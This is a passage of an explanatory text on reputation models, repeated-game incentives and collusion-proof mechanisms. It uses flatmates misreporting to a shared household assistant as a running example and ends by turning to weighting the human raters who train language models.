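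Lying also makes the buyer lose items she wants, because she has to go without them to make the seller think she values them less. Monotone, Phased and the delay method all depend on that loss. None of them estimates how honest she is, as a learner in a reputation model would. But Ana gives up nothing when she says 10 instead of 3, so an assistant that learns from ratings has to create a loss itself, as Huh and Kandasamy's lottery does.

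## Theory: when a good reputation is worth protecting and when it is worth faking

An assistant can also try to work out what kind of person it is dealing with. In a reputation model, it starts with a list of possible types, such as "always honest" or "usually exaggerates", gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. These probabilities are the person's reputation. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, contrast this with a looser usage, in which people speak of a lost reputation whenever a lie triggers an agreed punishment. The permanent exclusions in audit schemes fit the looser usage because they work whatever the assistant believes about the person's character.

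### Updating a belief about honesty

Suppose the assistant asks Ana before each decision whether it matters a lot to her. It expects an honest person to say yes half the time and an inflater to say yes nine times in ten. At first it is 80% sure that Ana is honest. If she says yes, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.69 .$$

Each yes multiplies the odds that she is honest by 5/9, and each no multiplies them by 5.

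| Ana's answers so far | Probability that she is honest |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One yes | 69% |
| Three yeses | 41% |
| Five yeses | 17% |
| Five yeses, then a no | 51% |

A single no offsets almost three yeses. If Ana knows this, she can say yes 73% of the time and keep her reputation roughly level, while an honest person would say yes only 50% of the time. Someone whose illness makes every night painful would soon look like an inflater, as also happens when the assistant compares people with one another.

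### What a patient person can secure

The best-known result about reputations of this kind comes from Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate it with a firm that serves a new customer in each round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The firm's payoffs are as follows:

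| | Customized product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2 | 0 |
| Low effort | 3 | 1 |

The firm always earns more in the current round by choosing low effort. Customers want the customized product only if they think high effort is more likely than not, so in a single sale they buy the standard product and the firm gets a payoff of 1.

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a committed type, which always makes a high effort, and an ordinary firm imitates that type. If customers expect high effort with probability $\pi$ and then observe it, Bayes' rule divides their probability that the firm is committed by $\pi$. They buy the standard product only when $\pi$ is at most 1/2, so each such sale at least doubles their probability that the firm is committed. That probability starts at 1% and can't exceed 100%, so they buy the standard product at most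 six times. The firm's average payoff per round is therefore at least $2\gamma^6$, which is 1.06 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.88 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out the general proof. Let $u^*$ be what a player would get if they could commit to their best action, and let $u_{\min}$ be the worst they can get while playing it. In every equilibrium, their average payoff is at least

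$$\gamma^{\kappa} u^* + (1-\gamma^{\kappa})\, u_{\min},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the initial probability of the committed type but not on $\gamma$. A very patient player thus gets almost $u^*$, however unlikely the committed type was at first.

If Ana takes the firm's place, honest reporting replaces high effort, and an assistant that believes her reports replaces the customized product. She can then earn its trust within a few rounds. But this result assumes that the assistant learns after every round whether she was honest, and that it does whatever seems best for that round alone, as a series of one-time customers would.

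A real assistant will meet Ana again, and Mailath and Samuelson show that this can undermine the result. In their example, one player always chooses an action that could earn both players 10 a round. The other player is sure of this but responds badly every other round, because departing from this pattern carries a 10% chance of permanent punishment. Keeping to the pattern earns about 9.5 a round, and departing from it earns at most $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$. The first player's average can fall almost to 1. The risk of punishment would not affect an assistant that follows a fixed, announced rule, but it might affect one that tries to anticipate its users' reactions.

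*Reputation in perturbed repeated games* proves a minimum payoff against a long-lived opponent that doesn't depend on which other types are possible, but it is generally lower than the minimum against short-lived opponents. In an example from Samuelson's *Reputations* (2012), two people want to meet but prefer different places. A person with a reputation for insisting on their favorite can secure a payoff of almost 3 a round against short-lived partners, but only about 2.25 against a long-lived one.

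### A reputation for caring intensely

The same theorem also applies to less welcome reputations. Samuelson's lectures begin with a chain store that faces a new rival in each round. The store earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if it accepts the rival's entry, and −1 if it fights. A rival that enters earns 2 if the store accepts it and −1 if the store fights, so it stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 2/3. If rivals initially think there is a 1% chance that the store always fights, a store that always fights will face at most 11 entries. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its average payoff is at least 4.37, compared with 2 if it accepted every rival.

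Ana can do something similar by starting a quarrel whenever the heating is off. An assistant that judges each evening separately will soon leave the heating on, whether or not the cold bothers her. Samuelson points out that if several committed types are possible, a patient player can choose which one to imitate. Ana will choose honesty only if the assistant treats people it considers honest better than people it considers desperate.

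Ana may be able to build this reputation just by saying yes repeatedly. Suppose the assistant thinks 5% of people have an illness that makes every cold night painful, and that everyone else honestly says yes half the time. After five yeses in a row, it puts the chance that Ana is ill at 63%, and after ten, at 98%. It could allow for healthy people imitating ill ones, but then a long run of yeses would also be weak evidence when the person really is ill.

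### Saving credibility for a large lie

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

Suppose Ana could gain 1 by lying about each of twenty small decisions, such as who gets the sofa. If she is honest about all of them, the assistant will believe her when she later exaggerates her need for the large bedroom, and that lie gains her 30. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, she gives up 8.8 in today's terms by being honest and gains only 3.6 from the bedroom, so she does better to lie about the small decisions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, she gives up 18.2 and gains 24.5, so she does better to wait and lie about the bedroom. Waiting becomes the better choice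 when $\gamma$ reaches about 0.96.

The assistant benefits somewhat from Ana's twenty truthful reports. But it can infer little from them about whether she is being truthful about the bedroom, because someone planning a large lie would have had the same record. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) uses the term "strategic honesty" for telling the truth to earn trust for a later lie. An assistant can limit the damage by checking important claims however good the person's record is, or by not counting trust earned on small decisions toward large ones.

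A person who wants to distort the truth regularly has a harder task. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) studies a sender who advises a series of listeners and whose only reason to be truthful is to be believed later. After each round, a noisy signal indicates what the sender knew. The sender can do as well as one able to commit to a strategy only if the best strategy to commit to is honest.

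### Hiding a preference that stays the same

Some patient people try to keep the assistant from learning anything about them. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller and a buyer who trade repeatedly, where each trade partly reveals what the good is worth to the buyer. The two may be unable to promise in advance not to exploit this information. The paper considers both a sequence of short contracts and a long contract that the parties can't promise not to renegotiate.

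People can have a strong incentive to hide their preferences. For example, suppose a parking space is worth 10 a week to some tenants and 4 to others. Once the landlord knows that a tenant values it at 10, he charges her 10 from then on, so she gains nothing more. If she refuses a first offer above 4, he concludes that she values it at 4 and charges 4 from the next week. Accepting a first price $p$ gives her $10 - p$, while refusing gives her $6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is her weekly discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, refusing is worth 6, more than she could gain by accepting any price above 4. So even a tenant with an effective horizon of two weeks hides her valuation, and patient buyers hold out against a pricing algorithm for the same reason.

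A shared assistant gives people an incentive to misreport if it uses their admissions against them. If Ana says that noise doesn't bother her and the assistant then gives her the room by the road permanently, she will wish she had complained. It could compensate her, for instance with first choice of the parking space, but she has to trust it to keep doing so after she has told it the truth.

### Why reputations fade

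In practice, an assistant usually sees only uncertain signs of whether a report was honest. Suppose a bad sign follows 10% of honest reports and 40% of inflated ones. If Ana either always reports honestly or always inflates, each bad sign divides the odds that she is honest by four. One bad sign would lower the assistant's confidence in her honesty from 60% to 27%, but from 99% only to 96%. Ana therefore risks the least by lying when her reputation is at its best.

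Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such reputations can't last. They assume that any sign can follow any behavior, that a long series of signs would reveal a person's steady behavior, and that the behavior the person is known for is not in their interest in a single round. If the person is in fact self-interested, then in every equilibrium the other side eventually becomes almost certain of it. For Ana, the argument runs as follows:

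1. Suppose the assistant's belief that she is unconditionally honest settles at some level above zero. The signs must then look the same whether she is unconditionally honest or self-interested, since otherwise it would go on learning.
2. So it must expect her to report honestly even if she is self-interested, and it takes her at her word.
3. But its belief has settled, so one more bad sign would hardly change it. A self-interested Ana would lie, which contradicts the second step.

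This is compatible with the earlier guarantee for patient players. Levine and Fudenberg fix the initial belief and let the player become more patient. Cripps and colleagues look at the distant future for a player whose patience is fixed, and a patient person can profit greatly from a reputation before it fades. Their follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), covers the case where the other side's beliefs are private, as an assistant's opinion of Ana usually would be.

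If the assistant could detect every lie with certainty, Ana could keep her reputation permanently, because her first lie would end it. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations can last if people's types change from time to time. In a model Samuelson describes, a firm sometimes gets a new owner, who may be competent or inept. Competent owners can then have reason to keep working hard, as long as the effort required is small enough, because customers are never quite sure whether the current owner is competent. If the owner never changes, too many good results destroy this incentive. An assistant could do something similar by giving old evidence less weight, so that nobody's record becomes so good that a bad sign hardly matters.

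### Patience as a deterrent and as a resource

Samuelson notes that patience strengthens the incentive to behave well in ordinary repeated games, because future punishments matter more, while in reputation models it makes a reputation easier to build, because the early sacrifices matter less.

The first role can be put in numbers. As an illustration, suppose a lie gains Ana 1 now, the assistant catches it with probability 0.05, and it then treats her in a way that costs her 0.3 in every later round. Honesty pays if

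$$0.05 \times 0.3 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ge 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{1.015} \approx 0.985 .$$

The same threshold applies if she plans to lie in every round until the assistant catches her. If all the other assumptions stay the same, better detection lowers it considerably:

| Chance of catching a lie | Discount factor needed | Effective horizon in rounds |
|---|---|---|
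| 5% | 0.985 | 68 |
| 10% | 0.971 | 34 |
| 20% | 0.943 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.870 | 8 |
| 100% | 0.769 | 4 |

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. If the assistant makes one decision a day and a flatmate has a 2% chance each day of moving out, her discount factor is at most 0.98, so a detection rate of 5% doesn't deter her from misreporting. Someone who can return under a new name may lose nothing by being caught.

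The expected penalty deters even a patient person only from small lies. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 1.5, which is enough to keep Ana honest about the sofa but far too little to stop her from lying about a bedroom worth 30. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it is about 15, which is still too little to keep her honest about the bedroom.

Patience deters lies that help the liar now but hurt them later, such as saying 10 to win tonight's argument. It encourages deceptions that hurt the deceiver at first but help them later, such as Ana's long wait for the bedroom and the tenant's refusal of the parking space. Longer relationships make those last two deceptions more attractive.

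Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the assistant can check what Ana tells it. If it never learns what a decision was worth to her, it can't catch her lying, and she won't be honest however patient she is. If it gets good evidence soon after each decision, a lie puts her future benefits at risk before she has gained much from it.

It also matters whether preferences change. If Ana's need for the car varies from day to day, a successful lie wins her the car for one day, and she has to risk lying again the next time. If her preference is fixed, one successful lie at the start can benefit her for years, so the assistant should check claims about permanent needs early and thoroughly.

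Finally, the incentive to misreport depends heavily on how the assistant uses what it learns. People have reason to mislead it if it gives less to those who admit they need less, or extra influence to those who seem to care about everything.

### Would the assistant carry out its threat?

In the illustration, Ana has to believe that the assistant will penalize her forever. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) examines such threats in a model where an adviser repeatedly reports to a decision-maker with different interests. The decision-maker's threat to ignore the adviser permanently after one lie can support honesty in the usual kind of equilibrium, but carrying it out hurts both sides because the decision-maker loses useful advice. After a lie, both would prefer to start again, and an adviser who expects this has less to fear from lying.

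Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require that the decision-maker and the adviser never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of their own plan. They proved that the decision-maker then can't get close to the best possible payoff, which comes from hearing the truth every time and acting on it purely in their own interest. A punishment is credible only if it leaves the decision-maker at least as well off as before the lie. But a decision-maker who was already getting the best payoff could match it only by making the same decisions, which would not punish the adviser.

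Honesty is still possible if the decision-maker gives the adviser some reward for it. In the simplest version of the model, the adviser tells the truth and the decision-maker sometimes chooses what the adviser wants. After a lie, the adviser still has to tell the truth, but the decision-maker sometimes chooses what the adviser likes least. An assistant could penalize Ana similarly by still listening to her but deciding some close cases against her. This is easier to keep up than ignoring her completely, because the assistant still learns when she has an urgent need.

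A shared assistant's threats are more credible than those in this model for two reasons. First, its developers can build a penalty into its software, although users may persuade them or the assistant to make exceptions. Second, Ben gains influence when Ana loses it, so he has no reason to agree to a fresh start, whereas in the model both sides want one.

### What honest people lose

Penalties based on uncertain evidence also fall on people who told the truth. Let $f$ be the chance that an honest report triggers a penalty, $d$ the chance that a lie does, and $g$ the gain from a lie. A penalty with a total cost of $P$ deters lying only if $(d-f)P \ge g$, so an honest person's expected loss per round is at least

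$$fP \ge \frac{f}{d-f}\, g .$$

With the earlier signs, where $f = 0.1$ and $d = 0.4$, honest people lose in every round a third of what a lie would gain. Noise lowers the best payoff by the same amount in a version of the firm example by Cripps and colleagues, if customers are certain that the firm is self-interested. With $f = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, the loss is a quarter of the gain from a lie. If the assistant could catch half of all lies with the same rate of false alarms, the loss would be 2% of that gain.

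False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the illustration above, suppose 1% of honest reports lead to the same permanent penalty. Even an honest person can expect the penalty after about 100 rounds, so they have less to lose by lying. The discount factor needed for honesty rises from 0.985 to 0.998, and the effective horizon from 68 to about 500 rounds. If the false-alarm rate is above about 1.2%, no discount factor makes honesty the better strategy.

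An assistant can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. It could collect 100 of the same signs as before and act only if at least 20 are bad. It would then penalize about one honest person in 500 and catch almost everyone who inflates every report. But someone who inflates only one report in five would produce about 16 bad signs and usually avoid the penalty.

Fear of being mistaken for dishonest can also make honest people misreport. Samuelson describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which a firm offers two services, such as a major and a minor repair, and only the firm knows which one a customer needs. A dishonest firm always recommends the major repair, and customers stop coming if they become too suspicious. An honest firm at risk of losing its customers this way will protect its reputation by doing a minor repair even when a major one is needed. Customers foresee this and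 stay away, so the honest firm loses its business too. A more patient firm cares more about its reputation, and its payoff falls to zero in the limit as its patience increases.

Ana could face the same problem under the yes-or-no rule at the start of this section. Suppose the assistant ignores anyone it considers less than 40% likely to be honest. After she truthfully says yes on three difficult evenings, its estimate for her is 41%, and another yes would lower it to 28%. If the fourth evening is just as bad, she has reason to say that it doesn't matter much.

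## Theory: when principals coordinate their reports

An assistant that checks each person's record separately can miss lies that several people tell together. Suppose a third flatmate, Carla, moves in with Ana and Ben, and she and Ben agree on what to report. *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (Csóka and Viczián, 2026) treats such a coalition as a single coordinator who knows everything its members know and chooses all their reports. Repetition makes coalitions more likely because people who meet repeatedly have more opportunities to collude, as Liu (2018) points out in *Collusion-Proof Dynamic Mechanisms*.

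### How a pact gets past checks on individuals

The simplest pact is for everyone to inflate their reports equally, which leaves no outlier for a method like Yin and colleagues' to detect. The flatmates gain nothing from this, but a group can gain if someone outside it loses. For example, a project team might call all its jobs urgent to get more of a company's shared computing time.

A coalition within the group can be harder to detect. Suppose the assistant gives a shared car each day to whichever flatmate reports the highest value, drawing lots to break ties. The car is worth 10 to each flatmate on half the days and 4 on the rest, independently of its value to the others. The assistant investigates anyone who reports 10 on clearly more than half the days.

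Ben and Carla agree that exactly one of them will say 10 each day. If only one of them really needs the car, that person says it. If both or neither need it, they take turns saying it. Each of them then says 10 on half of all days, as an honest person would. But the agreement removes the days when neither says 10, which would be a quarter of all days if they were honest. Those are the days when Ana could hope to get the car for something minor.

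| | Ana's average value per day | Ben's and Carla's, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3.08 | 3.08 | 9.25 |
| Ben and Carla take turns | 2.50 | 3.19 | 8.88 |

The pact also lasts only if its members gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose Ben and Carla both need the car and it is Carla's turn. If Ben also says 10, his chance of getting the car rises from 0 to 5/12, which is worth about 4.2 to him. If Carla responds by ending the pact, he loses about 0.1 a day from then on. He therefore keeps to the pact if his discount factor is at least 0.976, an effective horizon of 41 days. The patience that makes the assistant's penalties effective also makes pacts easier to sustain.

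Ben could cheat less visibly by telling Carla that he needs the car when he doesn't. The pair have the same problem with each other that the assistant has with all three of them, and can use similar solutions. Masaki Aoyagi (2003) studied bidders in repeated auctions who can't pay one another. Before each auction, they tell each other what the item is worth to them and agree on their bids, and those who let others win are favored in later auctions. He showed that if the bidders' values are independent, this kind of rotation earns them more than any scheme that ignores the past. Andrzej Skrzypacz and Hugo Hopenhayn (2004) found that bidders who can't talk to each other, and who see only who won each auction, can still collude and do better than with a fixed rota.

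Quotas can help a cartel too. Jackson and Sonnenschein mention that Martin Pesendorfer (2000) discussed a mechanism, related to their own, that colluding bidders could use to decide who wins which auction.

### Payments that reward joint exaggeration

A common way to give people a reason to report honestly is to pay each person the total benefit that the others report getting from the decision. Each person's own benefit plus the payment then equals the group's total, so everyone wants the decision that is best for the group. The unbalanced Team Mechanism works this way, but *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) gives an example in which two people can exploit it by exaggerating together.

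In each round, a "yes" is worth either 1,000 or −1 to each of two people, with equal probability and independently. A "no" is worth nothing. The mechanism chooses "yes" if the reported values add up to more than zero. Suppose the value to Ana is −1 but she reports 1,000:

- If Ben reports 1,000, the decision is "yes" whatever she says. Her lie costs her nothing and raises Ben's payment by 1,001.
- If Ben reports −1, her lie changes the decision from "no" to "yes". She loses 1 from the decision and another 1 through her payment, which is now Ben's −1. Ben gains 999.

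If both always report 1,000, each gets an average of 1,499.5 per round instead of 999.5. The decisions get only slightly worse. The only change is that the answer is "yes" even when neither wants it, which lowers the total benefit by an average of 0.5 per round. But the payments rise from 999.5 to 2,000 per round, at the expense of whoever funds them.

Ana and Ben don't have to discuss this. If Ana expects Ben to report 1,000, she loses nothing by doing the same. If each keeps reporting 1,000 only as long as the other does, whoever stops would lose 500 in every later round. Csóka notes that this is an equilibrium and that people could reach it without any agreement, especially if the relationship has no fixed end.

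Making the participants fund the payments doesn't solve the problem. In another of his examples, a project would benefit Ana and Ben by 1 or 4 each and cost Carla 6, so it is worthwhile only if Ana and Ben both value it at 4. In the rounds before the decision, each of them reports the current probability that they will value it at 4. The balanced Team Mechanism charges them for raising their report and pays them for lowering it, at a price equal to twice the other's previous report. When both report 0, the price is 0, so both can go up to 1 for free. The price is then 2, so both go back down to 0 and collect 2 each. The other participants share the cost of each payment equally. With three flatmates, Ana and Ben therefore gain 1 each and Carla loses 2. Ana and Ben can do this again in the next two rounds.

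An assistant that uses tokens instead of money could have the same problem. If it gives Ana tokens whenever Ben says her choice helped him, and does the same for Ben, each can get the other extra tokens by exaggerating.

### What quotas guarantee against coalitions

Jackson and Sonnenschein state that their quota mechanism is immune to manipulation by coalitions. More exactly, they proved that in any equilibrium, the maximum gain per decision for any member of a coalition that changes its reports goes to zero as the number of linked decisions grows.

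Separate quotas for each person would not be enough to achieve this. Under their pact over the car, Ben and Carla each meet a quota of 50 tens in 100 days, and each gains about 0.1 a day for as long as the pact lasts. For three or more people, the mechanism therefore includes a joint test. The assistant looks at all the decisions where one person made a particular report and counts how often each combination of the others' reports occurs. On the days when Ana says 10, for instance, Ben and Carla should both say 10 about a quarter of the time, but under their pact they never do. If the frequencies are too far from what independent honest people would produce, the assistant replaces the reports of the smallest group responsible with random ones that fit the quotas. It looks for the smallest group so that it doesn't penalize honest people along with the colluders.

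After this step, the others' reports look to each person as if they came from independent, honest people, whatever anyone has agreed. The quota therefore protects Ana from the pact for the same reason it protects two people from each other, and Ben's gain shrinks toward zero.

The proof relies heavily on people's preferences being independent of one another. If Ben and Carla are a couple who go to the same events, they will often need the car on the same days. Their honest reports would then fail the test, and the assistant would replace them with random ones.

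The joint test also needs far more data than counting each person's reports separately. In a flat of five where each person can make four different reports, each person's four flatmates can produce 256 combinations of reports. A few hundred decisions would give little evidence of whether each combination occurs as often as it should.

Finally, the test applies to a complete set of reports, so an assistant that decides day by day will already have acted on many coordinated reports before it notices a pattern. Jackson and Sonnenschein's extension to decisions made over time doesn't include the claim about coalitions.

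Other economists have asked more generally when repeated decisions can withstand coalitions. Azacis and Vida (2024), in *Fighting Collusion. An Implementation Theory Approach*, study a competition authority that wants firms' output to depend on costs that only the firms know. They work out when the firms can't collude to deceive it in any equilibrium. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model rules that use promises and punishments based on past behavior to deter coalitions. As with penalties for a single liar, a threat to punish a coalition is more credible if someone outside it, such as Ana, gains when the assistant carries out the threat.

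### Checking the total but not the person

The joint test compares reports with what an assistant would expect on average. If the assistant knew how many people really had a strong claim today, it could check the reports for a single decision. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies such a check in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know how much they value quality. Before anyone reports, an independent source announces a statistic about the number of participants of each type. The mechanism calculates the same statistic from the reports and cancels all trade if the two differ.

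Suppose five students share a flat, and those with an exam tomorrow get priority for a quiet evening. The university tells the assistant something about how many have an exam, but not who. To catch a lone liar, the assistant only needs to know whether the number is odd or even, because one false claim changes the reported number by one. In Vaccari's market, the smallest number of different announcements that will catch any lone liar is the number of seller types or the number of buyer types, whichever is larger, regardless of how many people take part.

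Two false claims don't change whether the total is odd or even, so this check misses them. To catch coalitions of up to $r$ people, the source can announce the remainder when the number of exams is divided by $r+1$. Suppose two of the five students have an exam and the assistant wants to catch pairs of liars. The source divides by 3 and announces a remainder of 2. If two of the other students falsely claim an exam, the total is 4 and the remainder is 1, so the assistant detects the lie. But if all three do, the total is 5 and the remainder is 2 again, so the assistant misses it.

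The check also misses people who swap reports. Suppose Ana has an exam but has finished revising, while Ben has no exam but wants a quiet evening. Ben says he has an exam, Ana says she has none, and Ben gives Ana his turn with the car in return. The total number of reported exams is still correct, so the assistant could not detect the swap even if it knew the exact number. Vaccari shows that, if swapping reports only gives people each other's outcomes, it is worthwhile only when there is a cycle of people who each like the next person's outcome at least as much as their own, and at least one of them likes it more. If the members can compensate one another, as Ben does with the car, the swap is worthwhile if it raises their total benefit. To prevent such swaps, the assistant needs evidence about individuals, such as Ben's exam timetable, or a rule that makes swapping unattractive.

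The announcement must come from a source independent of the reports it checks, because a total calculated from those reports will always match them. Such sources rarely exist for how strongly people feel. The penalty is also harsh, because one careless mistake cancels the arrangement for everyone. If several people have reported falsely, it may be impossible for any one of them to fix the problem alone.

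### A floor under every honest person

An assistant doesn't have to detect a coalition if it can limit what the coalition takes from others. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, describes a mechanism in which each person can secure a minimum expected payoff by being truthful, whatever everyone else does. These minimums add up to the highest total the group can achieve.

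This limits every coalition. Let $M$ be the highest possible expected total and $C_i$ the floor of person $i$. If the people outside the coalition are truthful, they get at least their floors, so the coalition's members together get at most

$$M - \sum_{i \text{ outside}} C_i \;=\; \sum_{i \text{ inside}} C_i .$$

They could have had this much by being honest. Compensating one another doesn't help, because it leaves their total unchanged.

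The floors come from how the mechanism handles payments. It processes reports one at a time. If Ben's report lowers Carla's expected benefit, he pays her the difference, and if it raises that benefit, she pays him. Other people's reports therefore can't change Carla's expected total. What she learns about her own preferences can raise or lower it, but if she is truthful, these changes average to zero.

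*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example in which a project is worth 10 or −6 to each of three people, with equal probability. The project goes ahead if the reported values add up to more than zero, which takes at least two tens. If everyone is honest, each person can expect 3. Csóka compares the paper's new payments with those of an older mechanism, AGV, which splits the cost of each person's payment equally among the others. Suppose the project is worth −6 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and both report 10. The table shows their combined payoff.

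| Carla's report | AGV, honest | AGV, joint lie | Guaranteed floors, honest | Guaranteed floors, joint lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Under AGV, the lie always raises Ana and Ben's combined payoff, and Ben can compensate Ana for a project she doesn't want. With guaranteed floors, the lie lowers their combined payoff by 1 either way. If Ana and Ben always report 10, an honest Carla averages 1 under AGV but still gets 3 with the floors.

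Csóka and Viczián note that with only two participants, AGV also guarantees each person a minimum payoff. An assistant that does well in tests with two users may therefore still be vulnerable to coalitions when a third joins.

### Floors without payments

Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, describes a version for repeated decisions that works without payments. The original mechanism requires advance information about each person's starting situation, such as how their values are distributed. The new one relies on people to report this information themselves and still protects anyone who reports it truthfully.

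In his example, three people share an item over $T$ rounds. Its value in each round is a random number between 2 and 14 for the first person and between 5 and 11 for the second, and it is always 8 for the third. Each person's target is what they would get on average per round if the other two people's values had the same distribution as theirs and the item always went to whoever valued it most. The targets are 3⅔, 3⅙ and 2⅔.

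The mechanism multiplies the first person's reports by 0.84 and the second's by 0.96, and gives the item to whoever has the highest result. It replaces payments with points in virtual accounts between pairs of people. In her account with the third person, for example, the first person loses about 2.8 points whenever she reports more than about 9.5, and gains about 1.7 otherwise. If she is honest, these changes average zero. If her losses in the account exceed a limit, the mechanism excludes her from all remaining rounds. Over 1,000 rounds the limit is about 640 points, so if she always reports more than 9.5, she is excluded after about 230 rounds. An honest person is unlikely to reach the limit through bad luck.

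This looseness lowers the floors, because a coalition can do some damage before the mechanism excludes its members. The first person's floor over all $T$ rounds is

$$3\tfrac{2}{3}\,T \;-\; 10.26\,\sqrt{T}\,\ln T \;-\; 13.25 .$$

The table compares it with a simple rota, which would give her the item every third round, at an average value of 8, no matter what anyone reports.

| Rounds | Guaranteed floor | Share of target | Simple rota |
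|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −119 | None | 267 |
| 1,000 | 1,412 | 39% | 2,667 |
| 10,000 | 27,204 | 74% | 26,667 |

Over 100 rounds the guarantee is worthless, since she can't get less than zero anyway. It becomes positive after about 244 rounds, but it exceeds what she would get from the rota only after about 8,700, or 24 years of daily decisions. Taking turns would better protect a household that worries about coalitions.

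These are worst-case figures, and an honest person will usually do better. Csóka conjectures that more advanced techniques could reduce the loss from order $\sqrt{T}\ln T$ to order $\ln T$, which would make the guarantee useful much sooner.

The floors don't ensure that people will be honest, even in the long run. Csóka stresses that they are a fallback, so nobody will accept less than their floor in equilibrium. In the example, the targets add up to 9.5 per round, while the best possible allocation yields about 9.94, so about 0.44 per round isn't guaranteed to anyone. The gap can be larger for other distributions, but Csóka proved that no rule can give everyone more than 1.283 times their target at once.

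### False and fresh identities

The floors also depend on the number of participants. If Ben registers two imaginary flatmates, he controls three of the five accounts. The first person in the example then has to share with four others instead of two, and her target falls from 3.67 to 2.4 per round. Fake accounts also weaken joint tests and count checks if the assistant can't tell how many real people are behind the reports. Flatmates and colleagues usually know who is who, but an assistant that serves a large online community may not.

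People can also escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) studied communities where anyone can do this. People still cooperate if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they build a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than this one.

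The dues must be at least as large as the gain from a lie. Suppose a lie is worth 4, newcomers get 1 less per round than established users, and the discount factor is 0.9. The newcomer period must then last at least six rounds. Honest newcomers lose just as much during this period. An entry fee would let the assistant trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out people who expect to gain little from taking part. Giving each person one identity that they can't replace avoids both problems, but someone then has to make sure that nobody gets two.

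Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami (2007) developed a way to limit the harm from false identities in recommender systems, which use many people's ratings to predict what someone will like. Their influence limiter gives each new account a very small reputation $R$ and works as follows:

1. It considers the raters one after another. Each rating can move the prediction only a fraction of the way toward what the rating suggests. The fraction is $R$, up to a maximum of 1.
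2. When the system learns whether the person liked the item, it works out how much the rating would have improved the prediction at full weight. It multiplies this by the fraction and adds the result to $R$, or subtracts it if the rating would have made the prediction worse.

An account can therefore do harm only by using up reputation. Beyond a small starting amount, it has to earn that reputation by improving other predictions by at least as much as the harm it does. Suppose the worst possible error in one prediction counts as 1. If each account starts with a reputation of 0.001, 1,000 false accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage in total, however they coordinate.

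This protection requires the system to ignore much of what honest newcomers tell it. If an honest person's ratings would improve each prediction by 0.1 at full weight, their reputation grows by 10% per rating and takes 73 ratings to reach 1. In that time, the system forgoes up to about 6 units of improvement from this one person to protect itself against a total damage of 1. In a 2008 follow-up, Resnick and Sami proved that any system that limits the damage must discard some information from each honest rater, and that the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of false accounts the system guards against.

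The influence limiter works because the system eventually learns whether each prediction was right. Without such feedback, an assistant can still pay people according to how well their reports fit together, but a group can then agree on a false answer and collect the payments. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings (2007) designed payments that, in some settings, make this unprofitable for coalitions of up to half of the people reporting, because the remaining honest reports carry enough weight to reduce the liars' payments.

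Their method requires people to observe the same thing, such as the quality of a hotel, so that each honest report helps to predict the others. An assistant could use it to ask the flatmates whether last night's restaurant was too noisy to talk in. But the assistant can't learn anything about Ana's and Ben's honesty from whether they agree about the heating, because each is reporting their own preference.

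## Simulated mechanisms: weighting the people whose feedback trains language models

To train a language model on human feedback, developers usually start with a model that has learned from example answers. They ask human raters to compare pairs of its answers and fit a reward model that gives higher scores to the answers the raters preferred. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that existing algorithms typically assume that all raters are alike. If raters want different things and the developer averages their ratings, each rater has a reason to exaggerate, as Ana did with the averaged thermostat requests.

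Raters can exaggerate in comparisons too. In the usual model, a rater chooses one answer over another with probability $1/(1+e^{-D})$, where $D$ is the difference between what the two are worth to her. If Ana mildly prefers short answers, she might choose the shorter one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.4. If she exaggerates by choosing it 95% of the time, the fitted difference is 2.9, about seven times as large.

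### Weighting raters by their record

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, let a rater's influence depend on how accurate their past reports were. One of their examples is a navigation company that trains a language model to describe traffic, using reports from drivers. The company and $N$ raters play a game over $T$ rounds, each perhaps a week long:

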